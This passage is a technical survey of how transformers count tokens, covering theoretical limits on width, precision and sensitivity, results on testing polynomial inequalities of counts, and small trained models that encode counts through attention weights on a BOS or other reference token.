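In CountAttend, an MLP must convert the weight 1/c into the count c. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* considers an MLP with one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a linear function of its input and replaces negative results with zero. The graph of the MLP's output against a single input is therefore a chain of straight segments, and each unit can add at most one bend. The number of segments needed to approximate the curve 1/x thus sets a minimum width for the MLP.

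The paper's lemma is that the MLP's width must grow in proportion to n, the length of the text, if its inputs range from 1/n to 1. This is correct if the MLP must be exact at 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/n. A straight line meets the curve in at most two points, so n points require at least n/2 segments.

However, the lemma requires only an output within 1/2 of the correct count, which is enough for rounding, and its proof fails under this requirement. According to the proof, there must be a bend between 1/k and 1/(k−3) for every k. For a stretch of c counts, the inequality behind this claim reduces to c² ≥ 4k − 2c, which is false for c = 3 from k = 4 onwards. As a counterexample, the line y = 199.6 − 9919x rounds to the correct count for every count from 91 to 109. A segment near the count k can cover about 2√k counts, so about √n segments are enough for all counts.

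| Longest text n | Segments for exact values (at least) | Segments if rounding is allowed (about) | Steepest slope (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 | 10⁴ |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 10⁸ |

The corrected width is a much smaller obstacle, but the slope is still a problem. Near x = 1/n, the count changes by one when x changes by about 1/n², so the MLP has to magnify its input, and any error in it, by about n².

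The lemma also assumes that the network outputs the count as a single number. A language model instead gives a score to every possible next token, and this can make the inversion unnecessary. Suppose that a head attends uniformly to n tokens and a BOS token, and writes down the class mass m of "a" and the weight b on the BOS token. Let the score of each possible answer j be

```
2jm - j²b = ( w² - (w - j)² ) / (n + 1)
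```

where w is the true number of "a"s. The score is highest for j = w. With six "a"s among twenty tokens, the answers 5, 6 and 7 get scores of 35/21, 36/21 and 35/21. The scores are linear in m and b, so the model needs no hidden units to compute them. But the correct answer wins by only 1/(n+1), so long texts again require large weights or precise arithmetic.

### More token types than dimensions

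The Welch bound, a result from signal processing, puts a number on the interference between token types in the histogram solution. If there are at least 2d token types in d dimensions, and all vectors have length one, then some pair has a dot product of at least 1/√(2d−1) in absolute value. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* takes a text of n tokens in which half are of one type in this pair and half are of the other. The reading is then wrong by at least

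```
(n/2) / √(2d - 1)
```

The paper's figure of √n comes from setting n equal to d. For a network of fixed size, the error grows faster, in proportion to the length of the text. With 64 dimensions, the error is at least 4.4 for a text of 100 tokens and at least 44 for a text of 1,000.

The theorem only covers readings by dot product. In exact arithmetic, a single dimension can hold a whole histogram. If "a", "b" and "c" have the values 1, 100 and 10,000, a text with four "a"s, two "b"s and three "c"s adds up to 30,204. The digits give all three counts, and this works for any text of fewer than 100 tokens. Each additional token type requires two more decimal digits.

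*When Can Transformers Count to n?* also has a theorem that accounts for numerical precision, for one-layer transformers that have to output the count of the most frequent token. In the proof, two people each know one half of a text, and no token occurs twice within a half. The answer is 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't. The two people can compute a head's output together by exchanging only partial sums for the softmax denominator and the weighted values, which takes about d × p bits for d dimensions and p-bit numbers. But deciding whether two sets overlap is known to take a number of bits proportional to their size. The product of dimension, number of heads and bits per number must therefore be at least proportional to the vocabulary size or the text length, whichever is smaller. A larger MLP doesn't help, because the information has to get through the attention layer first.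 More layers might help, because they can pass on a vector for every token instead of a single one.

For deeper networks, the paper limits sensitivity instead. A function is K-Lipschitz if moving its input by some distance changes its output by at most K times that distance. Take a transformer with L layers and H heads per layer, and assume that its token vectors have length at most R, its value matrices stretch vectors by at most a factor K1, and its MLPs are K2-Lipschitz. If the vocabulary has m token types in d dimensions, there is a text of N+1 tokens for which

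```
error >= N/2 - (H K1 K2)^L R / ( m^(1/d) - 1 )
```

The proof compares two texts that both end in "a". In one, N more "a"s come before the last token, and in the other, N "b"s do. The correct counts of "a" differ by N. If the vectors for "a" and "b" are close together, the network's outputs are also close, so at least one of them must be wrong. With N = 1,000 and outputs that differ by at most 100, one of them is off by at least 450. The proof finds two close vectors by using the fact that only so many points fit into a ball without some pair being close. It ignores position information by treating all copies of a token as identical. Its constant also leaves out the residual connections, which would make the constant larger.

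As the vocabulary size m grows, m^(1/d) increases, so the second term shrinks and the bound approaches N/2. The paper's discussion of this formula incorrectly has m^(1/d) approaching 1. Even so, vocabulary size hardly matters here for realistic networks. The proof shows that the closest two vectors are within 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) of each other, but two vectors of length at most R are never more than 2R apart, so vocabulary size matters only if m is larger than 2 to the power d, which for 64 dimensions means about 2 × 10¹⁹ token types. The part of the argument that matters in practice needs only two token types. The output has to change by N while the token vectors change by at most 2R, so the network's sensitivity has to grow with the length of the text.

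The paper's abstract describes a sharp transition at d = m, beyond which the weights must grow polynomially with the vocabulary. The Welch bound supports roughly this kind of threshold for the histogram solution, but the Lipschitz theorems don't, because m^(1/d) is barely above 1 when d is in the hundreds (about 1.014 for GPT-2's vocabulary and dimension).

### One more token at the end of a long text

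Barbero and colleagues compare a text with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They prove that as the text grows, the two texts' vectors at the last position, from which a language model predicts the next token, get arbitrarily close. They assume that all vectors stay within fixed bounds and that the influence of the position encodings fades to zero with distance.

The proof depends on the softmax. If the scores are bounded, the weight on any single token goes to zero as the text gets longer. The additional token therefore gets almost no weight in a long text, and the total change in the other weights also goes to zero. The last token is the same in both texts, so the residual connection carries the same vector forward, and the argument repeats in every layer. Once the difference is too small for the number format, the network gives both texts the same answer, and its count of the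 last token is wrong for at least one of them. CountAttend avoids this only by increasing its score gap with the length of the text, which a trained network with fixed weights and bounded vectors can't do indefinitely.

The theorem doesn't give the length at which this happens. Barbero and colleagues therefore measured the difference in Gemma 7B, an open Google model, using prompts that asked it to count the ones in a row of ones. With about 50 ones, adding another changed the final vector by an amount close to the limit of the number format's precision. When the digits varied, the difference shrank more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

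The assumption about positions may not hold in every model. Barbero and colleagues acknowledge later work showing that rotary encodings, a common way of making scores depend on distance, don't always fade as their inventors claimed. They also show that the weights need not converge if position-dependent differences persist. If one head's scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and another's alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, the absolute differences between their weights add up to about 0.92 at any even length. In the researchers' simulations with random, untrained vectors, however, the outputs for texts of n and n+1 tokens converged under all the encodings they tried, including rotary ones.

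They connect the theorem to mistakes made by Gemini 1.5, a 2024 model. When asked for the last digit of a long row of ones followed by a zero, the model began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. When asked to add up or count ones, it very often answered 100 once there were about 100 or more. The theorem fits the copying errors better than the counting errors. Two texts with nearly identical vectors should get the same answer, which could explain why a model confuses 120 with 121, but not why its answers are wrong by dozens. Even the copying errors depended on more than length, since a hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably.

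Another theorem in the paper bounds how strongly the final vector responds to each input token. Barbero and colleagues simplify the formula by treating the attention weights as independent of the input. The bound therefore doesn't cover counts carried by the weight on a reference token, because that weight must depend on the input to carry a count.

### Testing polynomials of the counts

*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves a positive result: softmax transformers with no mask and no position information can test any combination of polynomial inequalities in the counts. For example, they can test whether the number of "a"s times the number of "b"s is greater than the number of "c"s.

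The construction multiplies by averaging. Take a text with three "a"s, two "b"s and four "c"s, followed by an end marker, which makes ten tokens. A layer of uniform attention computes the frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 and writes them at every position. An MLP then keeps the 0.3 at the positions that hold a "b" and replaces it with 0 everywhere else. The next attention layer averages the result:

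```
(2 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.06 = (3 × 2) / 10²
```

To compare this with the number of "c"s, the network must compute 4/10². It keeps the frequency 0.4 only at the end marker and averages again, which gives 0.04. The difference of 0.02 is positive, so the network accepts the text. Higher powers take more layers, at most one attention layer for each degree of the polynomial.

The end marker occurs once however long the text is, so the doubling argument doesn't apply. Each letter has its own dimension, so the letters don't interfere with each other. Because the output is only yes or no, the network never has to invert an attention weight or produce a number that grows with the text. The same parameters therefore work at every length.

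This requires high precision, because the network in the example has to detect a surplus of 2 divided by the square of the length, which is 0.02 for ten tokens and 0.000002 for a thousand. Sälzer and colleagues count any positive value as a yes, and note that the proof still works if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length. If the network's outputs for yes and no had to differ by a fixed amount, its weights would have to grow with the square of the length, in line with the sensitivity argument above.

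Sälzer and colleagues prove that even with exact arithmetic, uniform attention without position information can't determine whether the number of "a"s is even. In a text containing only "a"s, each polynomial test depends on a single number, and a polynomial changes sign only finitely often. So beyond some length, the results of all the tests stop changing, while the count keeps alternating between even and odd.

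Sälzer and colleagues also trained transformers to decide whether the number of "b"s is at most the k-th power of the number of "a"s, for k from 1 to 5. After training on texts of up to 500 letters, the best models reached at least 99% accuracy on new texts of those lengths and 94% to 97% on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. These figures are weaker evidence for high powers than they appear. For k = 5, four "a"s allow up to 1,024 "b"s, so the correct answer for any text of 501 to 1,000 letters depends only on whether it contains at least four "a"s. A better test is k = 2, because the required number of "a"s rises from 22 at 500 letters to 32 at 1,000.

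The theoretical results are very different when numbers have a fixed number of bits. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study such networks with a causal mask and no position encodings. They point out that under fixed precision, a softmax can give nonzero weight to only a limited number of positions. If the smallest positive number were 1/256, for example, equal weights on more than 512 positions would all round to zero. They prove that these networks can recognise exactly the languages definable in a logic whose only operator for looking back tests whether something occurred earlier. By nesting this test, a formula can require at least two "a"s, or any other fixed minimum. But no single formula can express, for texts of every length, that there are more "a"s than "b"s.

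This is compatible with the result on polynomials because Sälzer and colleagues let the number of bits grow with the text. The training results also conflict less than they seem to. Li and Cotterell report perfect accuracy on longer strings for the languages inside their class and at least some errors for those outside it. For k = 1, where the model only has to compare two counts, Sälzer and colleagues report 95% on longer texts, which is a failure by that standard. A network with fixed precision can still compare counts correctly up to some length, but the logic doesn't determine that length.

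## Small transformers trained to count repeated tokens

Hand-set weights can make attention encode a frequency or a count, but training might never produce such weights. The histogram task is a convenient test of whether it does. For each token in a sequence, the model must output the number of times that token occurs in the sequence. Treating each letter as a token, the correct output for `hello` is 1, 1, 2, 2, 1. Several groups have trained small transformers on this task or close variants.

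### Training with and without a BOS token

Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on 50,000 random sequences of up to 100 letters from an alphabet of 26. The models had 256 dimensions and an MLP with 512 hidden neurons. For each task, they set the number of layers and heads according to the RASP program and trained four models of that size with different learning-rate settings.

With a BOS token, the histogram program needs one layer with one head, because `selector_width` can compute the count from the BOS token's weight. The best of the four models reached 100% accuracy on the test set. Its attention pattern on the sample text `aabbaabb` closely resembled that of the compiled program, in which each letter attends to the BOS token and to all copies of itself. The researchers had trained this model only on the correct answers, not on the attention pattern.

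Without a BOS token, the program needs two heads. Models with two heads averaged 99.9% and models with one head averaged 91.9%, so a second head helps about as much as the program predicts. But the attention patterns of the two-head models did not match the program, so the second head may not have been correcting for the first position.

These results have two limits. Weiss and colleagues compared the patterns by eye and did not test whether changing the BOS token's weight would change the model's answer. Their sequences also contain mostly small counts. In a random text of 50 letters, the letter at a given position occurs about three times on average, and the weights for small counts are far apart.

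### Relation-based and inventory-based counting

Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, studied the histogram task more systematically. Each sequence has ten tokens drawn from 32 types. The model has one attention head and an MLP with one hidden layer, which gives a score to each possible count. It has no position encodings or causal mask, and the head averages the token vectors instead of computing separate values.

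Behrens and colleagues varied the number of dimensions d and the number of hidden neurons p, each over 14 values from 1 to 128, and trained five models for every combination, for a total of 980 models for each version of the architecture. Every model trained on 10,000 new sequences in each of 500 epochs. They sampled the sequences so that all counts were almost equally common. If the tokens had been independent random draws, about 75% of the positions would have held a token that occurs only once, and a model could have reached that accuracy by always answering 1.

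They distinguish two strategies. In inventory-based counting, attention only has to average the tokens, and the MLP has a separate hidden neuron for each token type. Take a sequence with three "a"s, two "b"s and five other letters, and let the head attend uniformly. If the token vectors are orthogonal and have length one, the average contains 0.3 of the vector for "a" and 0.2 of the vector for "b". The residual connection then adds the vector of the current token. The neuron for each type measures how much of that type's vector is present and subtracts 1:

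| Current token | Neuron for "a" | Neuron for "b" |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.3 | 0.2 − 1, set to 0 |
| b | 0.3 − 1, set to 0 | 1 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2 |

After the ReLU, only the current token's neuron is active, and its activation is that token's frequency. The sequence length is always ten, so each frequency corresponds to exactly one count. This is the histogram solution from *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, with the residual connection determining which entry to read.

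In relation-based counting, the attention head compares the current token with all the others, and the result appears along a single direction that is the same for every token type, so one hidden neuron is enough to measure it. With 32 dimensions and ten possible counts, an MLP with one hidden neuron has 53 parameters, compared to 1,386 for one with 32.

One neuron is enough, even if its activation isn't proportional to the count. Each possible count gets its own score, so the MLP doesn't have to compute 1/x. The output layer can place the boundaries between answers anywhere between the ten activations that occur.

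The training results broadly agree with this account. When the head used a fixed set of weights for all inputs, models needed about as many hidden neurons as token types. One such model, with 64 dimensions and 64 hidden neurons, reached 100% accuracy. Its attention weights were about 0.16 from each position to itself and about 0.09 to every other position, whatever the tokens were. Behrens and colleagues then fed artificial mixtures of three token vectors into the MLP. The predicted count depended mainly on the proportion of the token in the residual connection, and only weakly on the proportions of the other two.

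Inventory-based counting also seems to have appeared in models trained to sort, a task whose output doesn't include counts. The RASP program for sorting has two layers, but Weiss and colleagues found that models with one layer sorted almost as well (99.0% on average), with fairly uniform attention. They conclude that these models had learned to count how often each token occurs, which is enough to produce the sorted sequence if the alphabet is limited. The alphabet had 100 tokens and the models had 256 dimensions, so each token could have its own direction.

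### Why a softmax needs a token that is different

Models with an ordinary softmax and no BOS token did not learn relation-based counting, even though their attention heads compute weights from the tokens and so can compare them. These models came close to 100% accuracy only when the number of dimensions and the number of hidden neurons both exceeded the number of token types.

To see why, suppose that every token vector has a coordinate with the value 1, which the model could use to count. Without a softmax, the head can give a weight of 1 to each copy of the current token and 0 to all other tokens. For a token with k copies, the head's output in this coordinate is then k, and with the residual connection it is k + 1. With a softmax, the weights sum to one, so the output is

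```
a_1 × 1 + a_2 × 1 + ... + a_10 × 1 = 1
```

for every sequence and every possible attention pattern. The residual connection makes it 2. If the coordinate had different values for different token types, the output would change, but it would also depend on which other tokens happened to be in the sequence. A single neuron couldn't separate these two influences.

The models have no position information, so they can't mark the last position as CountAttend does. A BOS token solves the problem because its vector can have a different value in the shared coordinate, which makes the output depend on the BOS token's weight. Models with a BOS token and a softmax reached about 100% accuracy whenever they had more dimensions than token types, even with very few hidden neurons. Models with neither a softmax nor a BOS token performed about as well in this range.

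Weiss and colleagues' models with one head and no BOS token had plenty of dimensions and hidden neurons for inventory-based counting, but they averaged only 91.9%. This is probably because their sequences varied in length from 0 to 100 letters, so the models needed the length as well as the frequency.

Even with a softmax and no BOS token, trained heads did not attend uniformly. In a model with 32 dimensions and 32 hidden neurons that reached 99.47% accuracy, each token attended more to its own copies than to other tokens. When Behrens and colleagues tested the MLP with artificial mixtures, its answer depended on the amount of the current token's own vector, as in inventory-based counting, though the attention pattern alone could be mistaken for relation-based counting. The head transmits the count in the class mass of that token, and the MLP has to read this mass along a different direction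 for each token type.

### A model whose BOS weight stands for the count

The clearest example of a trained reference token is the BOS token in the best model that Behrens and colleagues trained with two hidden neurons. The model has 45 dimensions, uses a softmax, and reaches 99.9% accuracy. The attention weight that a token places on the BOS token varies with how many times that token occurs, so the weight can encode the count.

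Unlike in the program by Weiss and colleagues, each token in the model attends less to its own copies than to other tokens. If the BOS token's score is about the same for every query, as the measured similarities between the vectors suggest, the softmax formula implies that the BOS token's weight rises with the count. This is because additional copies replace tokens that would have taken more of the attention. The head effectively counts the tokens that differ from the current one.

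The following table compares three ways the BOS token's weight can encode the number of copies, k, among ten tokens. The first is `selector_width`, which gives weight only to copies and the BOS token. The second is Behrens and colleagues' own construction, which gives copies and the BOS token a score of 1 and all other tokens a score of 0. The last column is an idealised version of the trained model, which gives copies no weight and all other tokens the same score as the BOS token.

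| Copies k | `selector_width`: 1/(1+k) | Construction with scores 1 and 0 | Copies get no weight: 1/(11−k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.128 | 0.167 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.500 |

All three columns give every count its own weight, which is enough for the output layer to recover the count. `selector_width` separates the small counts most clearly, while a head that avoids copies does so for the large ones. Only `selector_width` gives the same weight for the same count at every length. In a sequence of twenty tokens, a head that avoids copies would give the BOS token a weight of 1/(21−k), so a model trained on ten tokens would get the wrong answer. Training on a single length does not favor the code that works at every length.

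Behrens and colleagues also checked whether the MLP uses the BOS token's contribution. They put together artificial inputs for the MLP from the learned vectors of the BOS token and of two ordinary tokens, "B" and "D":

```
x' = α e_BOS + (1 - α) e_D + e_B
```

The last term stands for the residual connection, with "B" as the current token. The other two terms imitate the output of a head that puts a share α of its attention on the BOS token and the rest on "D". As the researchers varied α, the predicted count changed from one number to the next. They compared the values of α where it changed with the weights the model gave the BOS token for letters occurring one, three and five times. Repeating the test with other pairs of tokens gave nearly the same predictions for each α, so the predicted count depended on the amount of BOS in the mixture and hardly at all on the other tokens.

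This is better evidence than a heatmap, because the researchers set the quantity themselves and observed its effect on the answer. However, the test covers only the MLP, using artificial vectors, and doesn't change the attention weights inside a running model. The evidence that the head produces suitable weights comes separately, from the attention pattern, although an accuracy of 99.9% would be hard to explain if the two findings didn't fit together.

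Training became harder as the sequences got longer. Results were slightly worse with 15 tokens than with ten, and much worse with 30, even for models that could solve the task in theory. Behrens and colleagues suspect that the larger number of possible inputs makes optimisation harder, since they had not increased the amount of training. Adding another layer only slightly extended the range of sizes that worked.

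### Removing the softmax and layer normalisation

Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, also tried removing the softmax, since it may interfere with counting. Their task uses grids of coloured cells. For each cell, the model has to give the number of cells of the same colour, or 0 if the cell has the background colour. They trained one-layer models on random grids of up to 6 × 6 cells and tested them on larger ones.

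| Softmax | Layer normalisation | Feed-forward part | 6 × 6 | 9 × 9 | 12 × 12 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | After both parts | ReLU network | 32.48% | 24.56% | 27.37% | 30.76% |
| No | None | One linear layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No | After attention | One linear layer | 99.97% | 92.59% | 45.99% | 33.79% |
| No | After feed-forward part | One linear layer | 97.49% | 56.05% | 27.98% | 34.11% |

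The model without a softmax or layer normalisation remained perfect on grids of 100 × 100 cells. In a 3 × 3 grid, each cell gave an attention weight of about 0.23 to every cell of its own colour and about 0 to all others. The weights therefore add up to about 0.7 for three cells of one colour and about 0.45 for two, and the linear layer only has to divide by 0.23 to get the count. The payload is the same for every cell of a colour, and the total weight carries the count because it can grow with the number of cells.

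Ouellette and colleagues attribute the standard model's failure to the softmax, because with a softmax, a head that selects only the cells of one colour writes the same output however many there are. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because every model with a softmax also has layer normalisation, and the standard model has a different feed-forward part from the other three.

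The paper mentions neither position encodings nor a BOS token. By the doubling argument, a softmax model without them gives the same output for a single blue cell as for a 2 × 2 grid of blue cells, although the correct answers are 1 and 4. Such a model would fail on grids of varying size with or without layer normalisation, whatever its feed-forward part computed. Removing the softmax is one remedy, but the models that Weiss and colleagues trained kept it and counted correctly with a BOS token, on sequences of up to 100 letters.

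The evidence about layer normalisation is cleaner, because the last three models differ in nothing else. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, before applying a learned factor and offset to each entry. Consider a vector with ten entries, one of which is a count c while the others are 0. The mean is 0.1c and the standard deviation is 0.3c, so the first entry becomes

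```
(c - 0.1c) / 0.3c = 3
```

for every c. The count disappears completely unless the network prepares the vector in some way. The trained models did find a way to do this for the grid sizes they had seen. Ouellette and colleagues report that answers tended to be correct when the vectors entering the normalisation had a standard deviation near 0.001, and wrong when it was larger. A possible reason is the small constant that layer normalisation adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With its usual value of 0.00001, this constant outweighs the variance of such small vectors, so the divisor hardly changes from one vector to the next. Larger grids produce larger counts, and the trick stops working.

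The problem also occurs in networks without attention. Ouellette and colleagues trained small feed-forward networks to copy five numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, then tested them on numbers between −1 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.00008 without layer normalisation and 0.11 with it. Yang and Chiang's construction shows that a model with layer normalisation can still compare counts.

The failing models' accuracies of about 30% probably do not indicate partial counting. All three score roughly this on the largest grids, and many of the correct answers in the test data are 0 because of the background colour.

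### More token types than dimensions

Proofs about crowded token vectors suggest that a model should have trouble counting once there are more token types than dimensions. Behrens and colleagues found that this is not a strict limit, because the count only has to be right after rounding to a whole number. Rounding helps little in their constructions with one hidden neuron and no softmax, which would need at least 30 dimensions for 32 token types and sequences of ten tokens. A softmax suppresses the interference between similar tokens, as in CountAttend, so by their formula eight dimensions are enough for 32 token types (the paper gives seven).

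The trained models showed the same advantage. With a BOS token and a softmax, some came close to 100% accuracy even with fewer dimensions and fewer hidden neurons than token types. Results in this range varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random starting point. Models with fewer dimensions than token types did worse when Behrens and colleagues fixed the token vectors at random values instead of training them, which suggests that training arranges the vectors to suit the task. No trained model solved the task with just four dimensions, although a hand-built one can if the arithmetic is precise enough.

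*When Can Transformers Count to n?* reports experiments with larger vocabularies. The researchers trained models with 16, 32 and 64 dimensions to count every possible token in random sequences of 50, 100 or 200 tokens, drawn from between 16 and 512 token types. They trained each model five times. According to the abstract, performance drops strictly at the theoretical threshold, where the number of token types equals the number of dimensions, and the conclusion describes a sharp phase transition.

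In the reported results, the error rose steadily as the vocabulary grew, more slowly for models with more dimensions, and reached the level of guessing only when the vocabulary was sufficiently larger than the number of dimensions. With the number of dimensions fixed at 64, models with more layers and heads made smaller errors and failed at larger vocabulary sizes. A strict threshold that depended only on the number of dimensions and the vocabulary size would not move with added layers. The results support the weaker claim that a larger vocabulary makes counting harder and that more dimensions help.

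Even the steady rise is hard to interpret, because the paper divides the absolute error by the average count, which is the sequence length divided by the number of token types. This normalised error increases with the vocabulary even if the model counts equally well. In a sequence of 100 tokens, the average count is 6.25 for 16 token types and about 0.2 for 512. A model whose answers are off by 0.1 on average would have a normalised error of 0.016 with 16 types and 0.51 with 512. The paper says that guessing the average count becomes more accurate as the vocabulary grows. The absolute error of such guesses does fall, but their normalised error would rise from about 0.3 to 1.6.

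The researchers also trained models on sequences of 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of up to 400. The error rose sharply as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, even with the original 32 token types. This agrees with the other studies, in which models counted well beyond their training lengths only when they had neither softmax nor layer normalisation. The researchers didn't examine these models' attention weights, so the results don't show whether the models learned an inventory, a reference token or something else.

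### Which solution training chooses

A model with a BOS token and a wide MLP can use either relation-based or inventory-based counting. To find out which strategy such models use, Behrens and colleagues examined the singular values of the MLP's first weight matrix, which measure how strongly the MLP responds to each of a set of independent directions. An inventory for 32 token types should need 32 strong directions, and models that could only use an inventory showed a drop after the 32nd. In models that could also use relation-based counting, one direction was often much stronger than the rest, but there was still a small drop after the 32nd. These models may combine both strategies, but Behrens and colleagues leave the question open.

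Different training runs can also end in different solutions. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) reports several mechanisms for one task involving counting, each at its own local minimum of the training loss. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small change improves, so gradient descent can stop there even if a better solution exists elsewhere.

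Cui and colleagues mainly analyzed a simpler problem without counting, for which they could calculate the minima. A single attention layer learns to imitate another whose weights depend partly on the content of the tokens and partly on their positions. Each input consists of two random vectors. They found two solutions, one in which the weights depend largely on content and one in which they depend partly on position. The positional solution has the lower training loss when there are few training examples per dimension, and the content-based solution has the lower loss above a critical number.

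The lower loss doesn't guarantee that training finds that solution. In most of their experiments, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent close to the solution they wanted to reach, and for the content-based solution they started from the correct weights. From random starting points, training could end at either solution or get stuck at another. A mechanism found in one trained counting model is therefore weak evidence of what the same architecture would learn from other data or another starting point.

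Weiss and colleagues trained models on the double-histogram task, which requires two counts in succession. Models with two layers and two heads per layer averaged 99.0%. The average fell to 73.5% with one head per layer and to 40.5% with one layer, so the program gave a good estimate of the size required. However, the attention patterns did not match the program's. The researchers then trained another model with an added penalty for deviating from the program's attention weights, and it reached 99.9% and reproduced the patterns. Gradient descent can therefore fit a code that uses attention weights in two successive layers, but in this case it did so only when the researchers supplied target weights.

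The trained models show that a transformer can learn to carry a count in the attention weight on a BOS token, at least when it has one layer and is trained only to count. In GPT-2, a pretrained language model, each MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons, far fewer than the number of token types. No single layer could therefore hold an inventory with one neuron per token type, and counting with a reference token would take fewer neurons. But models trained only to count don't show whether learning to predict ordinary text would lead a model to learn an exact count at all.

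## Trained models that measure a count against a fixed token

The attention weights on a set of tokens give the set's size only relative to whatever else the head attends to. This ratio is the count if the head also attends to a single BOS token, or the count divided by the group's size if it attends to a group of tokens. A model that uses a group can still answer correctly as long as the group has the same size in every training example. *Contextual Counting* describes trained models of both kinds, which do about equally well on data like their training data but fail in different ways on other data.

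### Counting ones inside brackets

The input is a sequence of zeros and ones in which square brackets mark several regions, and the model has to give the number of ones in each region. In the short sequence

```
0 1 [ 1 0 1 ] 1 [ 1 ] 0
```

the correct answers are 2 and 1. The researchers trained their models on sequences of 512 tokens with exactly four regions. An encoder with one attention head reads the sequence. A decoder with one head then receives four labels, one per region, attends to the encoder's output, and gives a probability for every possible count. Most of the models have no MLP in the decoder, which makes the last step easier to trace.

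The best model has a causal mask, a BOS token and no position encodings, so the scores in its encoder depend only on the types of the two tokens. Each 1 attends only to the brackets before it. If both kinds of bracket have the same score, the share of attention on opening brackets identifies the region:

| Place of the 1 | Opening brackets so far | Closing brackets so far | Share on opening brackets |
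|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Region 2 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Region 3 | 3 | 2 | 3/5 |
| Region 4 | 4 | 3 | 4/7 |
| Any gap after a region | k | k | 1/2 |

The model uses this share, which is a class mass, as a label for the region. In a plot of the encoder's output for the 1s, those in the gaps between regions fell on a single point and the regions were separate, as the table predicts. Without a causal mask or position encodings, every 1 would attend to all the brackets and get the same label. All the models trained without a mask did very poorly.

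For each region label, the decoder's head attends to the ones in that region and to the BOS token. The scores for the possible counts are then

```
scores = n a_1 u_1 + a_BOS u_BOS
```

where n is the number of ones in the region, a_1 is the weight on each of them and a_BOS is the weight on the BOS token. The vectors u_1 and u_BOS are the two value vectors after the remaining linear layers, with one entry per possible count. They are constant after training. The weights depend on n as they do for any reference token: if each 1 scores g higher than the BOS token, a_BOS is 1/(1 + n exp(g)), and a_1 is exp(g) times as large.

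If the head attended only to the ones, a_1 would be 1/n. The n in front would cancel, and the scores would be u_1 for every region, however many ones it contained.

In the trained model, one of the two vectors rises with the count and the other falls, and their mixture peaks near n. The earlier rule for scoring possible answers without inverting a weight has the same form, with entries 2j in u_1 and −j² in u_BOS for each count j. If g is 0, the correct count's score is only 1/(n+1) higher than its neighbours', a lead of 0.2 for four ones and 0.02 for 49. The model's probabilities should therefore spread out as the count grows, as the researchers observed in the trained model. This may also be why the best models always had the correct count among their top five answers but ranked it first in slightly fewer than 100% of cases.

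The researchers compared the formula with the model's output for several values of n and found a close match. Since they took the vectors and weights from the model, the match mainly confirms that tokens other than the BOS token and the region's ones contribute little. Changing the input in ways that alter the reference is a stronger test.

### Three references that look alike in training

The researchers tested the trained models on sequences of 300 tokens and on sequences with three regions. Only a few of the models that did well on the original task still did well on the shorter sequences. The others did no better than guessing because of the reference token they used.

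The best model without a BOS token attends to the 1s in the region and to the closing brackets. After the linear layers, the brackets' value vectors are almost identical to those of the BOS token in the model that has one. Training sequences always have four closing brackets, so the brackets are a fixed reference as long as the number of regions doesn't change.

Suppose a region contains 12 ones and the head gives the ones and all closing brackets the same score. With four regions, as in training, the ones get 12/16 = 0.75 of the attention and the brackets get 0.25, and the model has learned to answer 12 for this mixture. With three regions, the same 12 ones get 12/15 = 0.8. In training, the ones got 0.8 when there were 16 of them (16/20), so the model answers 16.

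The model overestimates every count by a third for any score gap g, because the ratio of the two masses is n exp(g)/4 in training and n exp(g)/3 in the test.

A third kind of model uses the zeros as its reference. About half of the tokens are zeros, so a sequence of 512 tokens with four regions has about 252 of them, and one of 300 tokens has about 146. For the region with 12 ones, the three references give these answers in the idealised case:

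| Reference | 512 tokens, 4 regions (training) | 300 tokens, 4 regions | 512 tokens, 3 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOS token | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Closing brackets | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Zeros | about 12 | about 21 | about 12 |

The reported failures follow the same pattern. The solution based on brackets still works when the length changes but fails with fewer regions, while the one based on zeros does the opposite. Zeros are also a slightly unreliable reference at the training length, because their number typically varies by about 11, or 4%, between sequences. An error of 4% hardly matters for a count of 12 ones, but it would shift a count of 100 by about four.

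A bracket can serve as the fixed reference. The proof that such a model can solve the task uses the opening bracket of the region being counted. The head attends to only that region, so it always attends to exactly one opening bracket, however many regions the sequence has. The trained model failed because it attended to the closing brackets of all the regions.

Adding a BOS token doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to use it as a reference. One model with an MLP added to its decoder ignored the BOS token and used the closing brackets instead. On sequences with four regions, four brackets are as good a reference as one BOS token, so the training data doesn't favour the solution that generalises. A model that counts correctly and gives the BOS token a large weight may still be using some other token as its reference.

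A reference token can also help a model that needs a frequency. If "a" followed every earlier occurrence of the current context, an induction head that averages what came next gives "a" a probability of 1, whether the context has occurred once or three times. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a construction in which attention to the BOS token adds pseudo-counts, imaginary observations that make the predicted probabilities less extreme. Suppose there are four letters and the BOS token has as much weight as four matches, adding one pseudo-count for each letter. The probability of "a" is then (1+1)/(1+4) = 0.4 after one match and (3+1)/(3+4), or about 0.57, after three. The BOS token's share of the attention falls from 4/5 to 4/7, so the prediction depends on the number of matches as well as on the letters that followed them.

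### Position as a count of earlier tokens

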